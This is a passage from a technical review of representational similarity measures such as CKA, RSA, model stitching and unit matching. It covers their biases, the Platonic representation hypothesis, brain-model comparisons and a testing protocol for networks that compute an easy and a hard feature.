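Murphy and colleagues compared two convolutional networks with brain responses to photographs, using fMRI data for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) data, which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, for 1,854. Ordinary CKA was high even when they replaced the brain data with random numbers, and nearly as high when they shuffled the brain data so that each response was paired with the wrong image. Debiased CKA was zero in both cases. With each response paired with the correct image, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still zero for MEG.

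Even after debiasing, CKA scores are too low when only a few neurons are recorded. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that random variation from the choice of neurons inflates the squared similarities in CKA's denominator.

Using more inputs or a better estimator removes inflation but not dominance, which arises in the CKA formula in section 2 even though that formula assumes unlimited inputs. Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimator, and a few images still dominated their scores. The two problems can occur together. Cui and colleagues reported a score of 0.99 between random networks, but they used only 20 images and the ordinary estimator, so inflation may account for part of that score.

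### Do large models converge?

Both problems affect the Platonic representation hypothesis, a prominent claim about AI models that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. The proposed reason is that they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

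*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the analysis with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It identified two ways that model size alone could raise the scores. Larger models have wider layers, which inflates CKA as described above. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so having more pairs to choose from raises the best score expected by chance.

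To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and texts many times and recomputed the best match each time. They took a high percentile of these chance scores as a threshold $\tau$ and rescaled the observed score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

This calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated scores did not increase systematically with model size. The correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours, which measures how often two models agree on which inputs are closest to a given input. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart inputs are.

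Calibration doesn't stop one feature from dominating the score. With 1,000 inputs, the threshold for two networks in the running example would be about 0.004, so networks that share only the easy feature would still score 0.99. The agreement on neighbours is therefore better evidence that image and text models have something in common than that they compute the same things.

In the other track of the Re-Align Challenge, competitors had to find the 20 vision models, out of 141, with the highest average CKA. The winning entry, described in *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, consisted of small convolutional networks and scored 0.759, against 0.556 for the organisers' baseline. One would expect large models to win if similarity came mainly from greater ability. The winners suggest that small networks have too little capacity to develop different representations, so they rely on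 the category differences that every classifier needs, but they did not test this explanation.

### Models that predict the brain equally well

Conwell and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI models with different architectures differ surprisingly little in how closely they match brain activity. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that dominant features may be part of the reason. If every model learns the simplest or most common features whatever its training objective, and those features account for most of the variance in its representations, the models will score about the same regardless of what else they compute.

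The running example shows how small the remaining differences could be. If a brain region represents both features, a model with only the easy one still has a CKA of 0.995 with it. The gap is slightly larger with a linear regression that predicts the region's activity, which explains 91% of the variance from this model and 100% from a model with both features. Noise in brain recordings could easily hide either difference. This could explain Conwell and colleagues' result, but nobody has shown that it does.

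Researchers can test whether a method would pick out the right model by applying it to data generated from a known one. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation: When the Best-Fitting Model Isn't the Right One*, Avitan and Golan (2025) fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements of which image is the odd one out. They then generated artificial judgements from each fitted model and fitted all 20 models to each artificial dataset. Such a test can reveal when the best-fitting model is not the one that generated the data.

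Noise ceilings based on how well one person's brain activity predicts another's also complicate these comparisons. A linear regression from the hidden units of one of the two small "exclusive or" networks in section 4 to those of the other explains exactly one third of the variance. A between-subject ceiling would count the other two thirds as noise, although neither network contains any.

Suppose that 50% of the variance in each of two brains comes from an easy feature that both encode in the same way. Another 30% comes from a hard feature that each brain computes in its own way, and the remaining 20% is measurement noise. Each brain then predicts 50% of the variance in the other. A model with only the easy feature also predicts 50%, so it reaches the ceiling and seems to explain all the explainable variance.

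Repeated measurements of the same person would reveal the problem by showing that 80% of the variance is reliable. The gap between this within-subject ceiling and the between-subject ceiling is an upper limit on how much the between-subject ceiling misses. The gap doesn't establish whether the brain uses the missed activity.

### Convergence as a real constraint

Similar scores may still be informative. If every network learns the same easy features first, that reflects what networks can learn from the data, and finding the same features in a brain would tell us something about the brain too. There may also be few efficient solutions, one reason being that noise in the weights favours a particular arrangement of the hidden layer (Section 6). Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, go further and argue that convergence is probably inevitable for sufficiently demanding tasks.

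After calibration, image and text models still agreed on which inputs were neighbours. This supports this reading, because the agreement would be hard to explain unless the data constrained both kinds of model. But constraints can produce agreement without making networks better at their task. Umar and Laio (2026) found in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* that networks trained on cleaner data had more similar representations, but that greater similarity did not always come with better generalisation.

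The two explanations are compatible, since a constraint on learning could be why the same easy features dominate everywhere. But they make different predictions about the remaining features. When stimuli hold the dominant features constant, models and brains should still agree if constraints determine the whole solution, but agreement should fall to chance if only the dominant features converge. The dog photographs are the closest test so far, but the competitors selected them for disagreement, so they can't show whether the remaining features also converge.

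## Which other measures and tests detect what the scores miss?

A defender of RSA and CKA can answer many of the failures described so far by saying that neither method was designed to establish a shared mechanism. Both summarise how far apart a system's activity patterns are for one set of inputs, and those distances affect what a later layer or brain region could read out. Bertram and colleagues criticise the scores but take a similar view, writing that their results limit the conclusions the scores can support but do not invalidate the scores.

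This defence is fair. Two theoretical results make it more precise and explain why a score can accurately summarise readouts and still miss a feature.

### CKA as average agreement between readouts

A readout is a weighted sum of a system's activity, fitted to a target such as the parity of each input. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that linear CKA measures how well two systems' readouts agree, averaged over many targets.

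Let $z$ list the target's value for each of $n$ inputs, and let $X$ hold one system's centered activity. Harvey and colleagues choose the readout weights $w$ that maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\,z^\top X w - \frac{1}{2}\,w^\top G\, w$$

The first term rewards agreement with the target, and the second subtracts a cost that depends on the matrix $G$. CKA corresponds to the simplest choice, $G = bI$, where only the size of the weights costs anything. The best weights are then $X^\top z/(nb)$, and the readout is $Kz/(nb)$, where $K$ is the Gram matrix. The second system's readout is $Lz/(nb)$, so the inner product of the two is

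$$\frac{z^\top K L\, z}{n^2b^2}$$

Averaging the agreement over targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated, such as random yes-or-no labels, gives $\mathrm{tr}(KL)/(n^2b^2)$. Dividing this by the geometric mean of the two systems' average agreements with themselves gives CKA exactly.

The penalty on weights explains the hundredfold gap between the easy and the hard feature in section 2. Random labels contain both features in equal, small amounts, but the readout returns each feature multiplied by its variance. The easy feature is therefore ten times larger than the hard one in each system's output, and a hundred times larger in the product of the two outputs. Unlike a trained network, this readout cannot use larger output weights to make up for a weak signal.

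If $G$ is the covariance of the activity instead, the readout becomes ordinary regression, which returns both features at full size. The average is then a form of CCA, which small noise can distort. Kornblith and colleagues had already noted that a regularised form of CCA covers the range between these extremes. In the running example, the easy feature has variance 0.50 and the hard one 0.05. If we add a weight penalty of 0.05 to the covariance, networks that share only the easy feature score 0.77, and networks that share only the hard one score 0.23. But two networks that share both features and differ only in 45 directions of small noise score 0.46, while CKA gives them 0.98.

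### How an average hides a failed task

Because CKA averages over features, it can be high when one network lacks a feature that the other represents, even if no feature dominates. If two networks each represent 20 features with equal variance and share 19 of them, their CKA is 0.95, but a readout of the first network's twentieth feature fails in the second.

Harvey and colleagues also define a best-case and a worst-case score, the highest and lowest agreement that any single target can produce. They are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\frac{1}{2}(KL + LK)$, up to a constant factor. The worst-case score is too pessimistic for finding a failed task. It can't exceed zero, even for two identical networks, because the activity is centered and so a target with the same value for every input produces no agreement.

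Procrustes distance, another measure of shape, doesn't solve the problem either. Harvey and colleagues proved that if the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised representations is small, the average difference between their readouts is also small. But a small average difference may not mean a small Procrustes distance if the difference is spread over many directions. Procrustes distance is therefore stricter than the average readout difference, but its guarantee still covers only that average.

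One suggestion is to choose particular readout targets instead. If the target is a hard feature that only one of two networks computes, a readout from that network reproduces the feature, but a readout from the other does not. This test reveals a difference that the similarity scores miss, but only if the researcher already knows which feature to test.

### Usable information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines similarity by what a limited family of predictors, such as all linear ones, could extract from a representation. The usable information about a task is how much the family's lowest possible prediction error falls when its predictors are given the representation.

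Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to what the other provides. They are representationally similar if neither adds usable information about the entire input. Representational similarity implies functional similarity on every deterministic task, because such a task is a function of the input. The reverse doesn't hold, because two networks can solve the same task but discard different irrelevant information.

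Almudévar and Ortega tested this on 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability of high functional similarity, but many pairs with low representational similarity were also functionally similar. In MLPs, CKA and RSA closely followed the new measure of representational similarity, with $R^2$ values of 0.94 and 0.91.

The guarantee applies only to representations that are exactly equivalent. Nearly equivalent representations can still differ in a hard feature, so high scores between networks that compute different things don't contradict it.

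"Functional" also has a weaker meaning here than in section 1's definition of computational similarity, because it refers to what a new output layer could extract, not what the network outputs. The two copies of network D in section 6 therefore count as functionally similar for both colour and shape, although each outputs only one of them.

### Two test cases for the alternatives

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to ordinary RSA and CKA. Two small cases from earlier sections show what some of them fix.

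In the shared-easy pair, both networks compute the same easy feature but different hard ones. Each feature has one unit and the same variance as in the running example. A faithful measure would place this pair about halfway between identical and unrelated. The exclusive-or pair is the two tiny networks from section 4, which give the same answers by different methods. A measure of computational similarity should score them at 1.

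| Measure | Shared-easy pair | Exclusive-or pair |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| CKA after reweighting one network's units | 0.995 | 0.20 |
| Canonical CKA | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One-to-one matching of units | 0.50 | 0 |
| Stitching, share of accuracy kept | 0.75 | 1 |

### Reweighting the features

Feature-reweighted RSA gives each unit or feature of a model its own weight. The researcher fits the weights to match the model's RDM to that of a brain or another network on some inputs, then tests the match on others.

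This helps when two systems represent the same features with different variances. For networks E and F in section 6, it raises CKA from 0.02 to 1.

Reweighting doesn't remove an imbalance in the target, because the weights are still fitted to the target's distances. In the shared-easy pair, the best fit gives the hard feature of the reweighted network zero weight, and the score rises slightly. Regression has a similar weakness, because predicting high-variance activity improves its fit most. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) groups RSA and regression-based models of brain activity as variance-weighted measures.

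The fitted weight of the hard feature can be more informative than the score if the researcher has included that feature in the model. However, reweighting also makes the comparison more flexible, so a model that merely contains the right information can match a target.

### Contravariance theory and canonical scores

Contravariance is the idea, from section 6, that harder tasks have fewer solutions. Cao and Yamins proposed it informally in 2024, and Yamins and Nayebi turned it into theorems. They call a task hard if it forces a layer to use many of its nonlinear units.

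One theorem shows that if two networks' activity is related by an invertible linear map at two adjacent layers, every unit that the task uses in one network must match a unit in the other, up to scale. Between those layers, each ReLU's response bends where its input crosses zero. An invertible linear map can't remove a bend, so the bends must occur at the same places in both networks.

Another theorem covers networks without redundant units. If such networks agree at the last layer up to a linear map, they must also agree at each earlier layer, apart from rare exceptions.

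These theorems don't make ordinary CKA reliable, because duplicated units can still change the score, as in section 6. Suppose two networks compute the same function from the same two features, with unrelated responses of equal size. One network has $M$ copies of the unit for the first feature, and the other has $M$ copies of the unit for the second. Their score is then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

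This is 0.60 with three copies and 0.20 with ten.

Yamins and Nayebi therefore define canonical versions of RSA and CKA. They merge duplicate units, drop redundant ones and rescale the $m$ essential units that remain to the same size. If $f_j$ lists the responses of unit $j$ across the inputs, the matrix for comparison is

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{f_j f_j^\top}{\lVert f_j\rVert^2}$$

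Another version weights each unit by the size of its activity times the size of its output weights. A weakly active unit with large output weights can then count as much as a strongly active unit with small ones. For the shared-easy pair, both versions give 0.50 if the features drive outputs of equal size.

But weighting units equally doesn't weight task features equally. In the layer from Section 3, four units count ones to compute parity. If a fifth unit carries an easy bit, the version with equal weights gives parity four times as much weight as the bit. The exclusive-or pair still scores only 0.18, because its two methods use different units.

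Canonical scores are hard to apply. The researcher has to identify the essential units, and the proof that these units are unique depends on an assumption that Yamins and Nayebi say may fail for some architectures. In brain recordings, no correction can restore units that the electrodes missed. If a region consists of four equal patches with unrelated features, a recording from one patch has a similarity of only 0.5 with the whole region.

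Yamins and Nayebi conclude that the search for the right measure is "a bit moot" when tasks are hard enough. This goes further than the evidence, since nobody knows how close trained networks or brains are to having no redundant units. Their theory also predicts that linear regression will follow behaviour better than ordinary RSA and CKA do, but Bo and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. Yamins and Nayebi reply that many networks in that study had random filters and performed poorly, so the theory doesn't apply to them. That is plausible, but they have not yet tested the prediction on networks that meet its conditions.

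### Model stitching

Stitching feeds one network's activity into the later layers of another through a small trained layer, the stitcher. If the combined network's outputs are correct, the first network's activity contains the information the later layers require. Because the stitcher is trained to reduce output errors, it can amplify a weak feature as much as necessary, so the result doesn't depend on how much variance the feature accounts for.

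For the shared-easy pair, the combined network has 100% accuracy on the easy feature and 50%, or chance, on the hard one, which averages 75%. For the exclusive-or pair, a linear stitcher can subtract the "both" unit from the "at least one" unit, then send the result to the other network's "only the first" unit and zero to its "only the second" unit. The output layer adds these two units, which gives the right answer for every input. Stitching also works in the opposite direction, so this pair scores 1.

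Almudévar and Ortega showed that training a stitcher amounts to estimating how much usable information one representation lacks. They also showed why researchers have to test both directions. A network with both features can supply everything that an easy-only network needs, but the easy-only network can't supply the hard feature. Their score is the lower of the two directions' accuracy ratios, which often differed considerably in their experiments.

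The main danger is that the stitcher computes the feature itself. Given the four input bits, a nonlinear stitcher could learn to compute parity, the hard feature, and a network that only passes on its input would then appear to compute it. A linear stitcher reduces this risk, but its success still shows only that the information is available, not that the original network used it.

Stitching also takes more compute than CKA, because it requires training two stitchers for each pair of layers. Its scores vary with how well that training goes. Almudévar and Ortega tested only supervised vision models, did not include Transformers, and never stitched an MLP to a convolutional network.

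### Matching individual units

*ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes a strict method that pairs each unit in one network with one unit in the other and averages the correlations between paired units. Khosla and Williams proposed soft matching, which relaxes this by letting a unit split its match among several others, so the networks can have different widths.

Correlation removes differences in scale between units, which is why the shared-easy pair scores 0.50. This correction works only if each feature has its own unit. If every unit mixes the two features in the usual proportions, the average correlation is 0.91 for networks that share only the easy feature and 0.09 for those that share only the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues make this objection to soft matching, because it still relies on correlations, which depend on the variance within each unit. The units in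 their MLPs resemble the mixed case.

Unit matching can detect the reorganised units that RSA and CKA missed in section 6, but its score also changes when the computation doesn't. If we rotate network A's activity by 45 degrees and adjust the next layer to compensate, CKA stays at 1 while the matching score falls to 0.67. In Transformers, the result also depends on which activations are compared, since Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts matching units inside the MLPs but not in the residual stream.

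### Predicting scores from the weights

*Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) proposes PARIS, a method for comparing networks without recording new activity. PARIS describes the computation that leads to a layer as a graph of operations and weights. A separate network learns to predict the similarity of two layers from their graphs, and can then compare models it has not seen. Reordering the hidden units only relabels the graph, so it doesn't affect the prediction.

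PARIS compares computation graphs, but it is trained on scores computed from activity. These include CKA, agreement on nearest neighbours and disagreement between linear readouts. If it learned to predict CKA perfectly, it would give the shared-easy pair a score of 0.99. It would also reproduce any imbalance in the reference inputs used to compute the training scores.

PARIS is more useful as a search tool. Lin and colleagues report that it selected good layers for stitching, although they did not train it on stitching results. Someone with a large collection of models could use it to find promising pairs and then test them directly.

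### Why a new metric or intervention may not be enough

Lampinen and colleagues doubt that changing the metric alone can solve the problem. A measure could ignore variance, but it would then give more weight to noise. In the last hidden layer of their network, 97% of the weight would go to the 62 directions that don't affect the outputs.

Interventions provide stronger evidence because researchers change the activity and observe the effect. But researchers usually use regression, principal components or clustering to choose what to change. If those tools miss the hard feature, nobody will intervene on it, and successful interventions on the easy feature won't reveal that the hard one was missed.

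Lampinen and colleagues recommend characterising a system's behaviour as completely as possible, across varied conditions, and then looking for the activity behind each part of it. In their MLP, a researcher who knew about both outputs would quickly notice that the easy feature's direction doesn't control the parity answers, and would have a reason to keep looking for what does.

### A protocol for the easy-and-hard network

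Suppose an MLP outputs the value of one bit and the parity of four others, and we want to know whether another network computes the same features.

1. List the behaviours. We run both networks on held-out inputs and record the accuracy of each output separately. We then flip one input bit at a time. For the easy output, only one bit changes the answer, while for parity any of four bits does. Trying all 16 combinations of those four bits identifies the function. If we can observe the outputs of both networks, this step already answers whether they are computationally similar on the inputs tested. The later steps reveal which activity is responsible and how far to trust a similarity score, which matters most when we can record only activity, as in many brain studies. With photographs, we can't flip a feature that we haven't thought of, so the list may be incomplete.

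2. Measure variance and decodability for each feature. If a linear classifier can decode both features but one explains far more variance, as in this MLP, RSA and CKA will mostly reflect that one. The regression on all 16 bit patterns from section 3 also captures intermediate steps towards parity. Neither measurement shows that the network uses the information. A feature that we don't know about can't enter the regression at all.

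3. Compare the networks with the dominant feature held constant. We compute the score only for inputs where the easy bit is 1, then only for those where it is 0. In the idealised case, as section 7 showed, the score then depends only on the hard feature. A low score still doesn't prove that the computations differ, because two networks can compute parity through different steps. Each binary feature that we hold constant also halves the number of inputs. With four of them, 1,000 inputs shrink to about 62, and the approximation in section 7 gives a CKA of 0.50 even for two unrelated layers of 64 units. We should therefore use the debiased version and compare the result with random subsets of the same size. If we don't know the dominant feature, we could group inputs by their position on the largest principal component, but that component may mix several features.

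4. Intervene on each feature. We shift the activity along each feature's direction, as in section 3, and check that only the matching answers change. We also remove each direction by setting all activity along it to its average. If parity accuracy stays above chance after we remove parity's direction, other activity must carry parity too. To compare the networks, we stitch them in both directions and report the accuracy for each output, because an overall average could hide a failure on parity. All of this tests only the features from the earlier steps.

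5. Test inputs where the features disagree. Suppose the easy bit and parity have the same value in 95% of the training data. A network that used the easy bit for both outputs would get 95% on parity and seem competent, but on the inputs where the two differ it would get 0%. We should also try inputs outside the training range, since the bracket networks in section 4 differed mainly on deeper nesting. If we don't know the features, we can't construct such conflicts on purpose, but we can search for inputs on which the two networks give different answers. Any such input proves that the networks do not compute exactly the same function, and a group of them may suggest a feature to take back to step 2. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed the inputs that matter.
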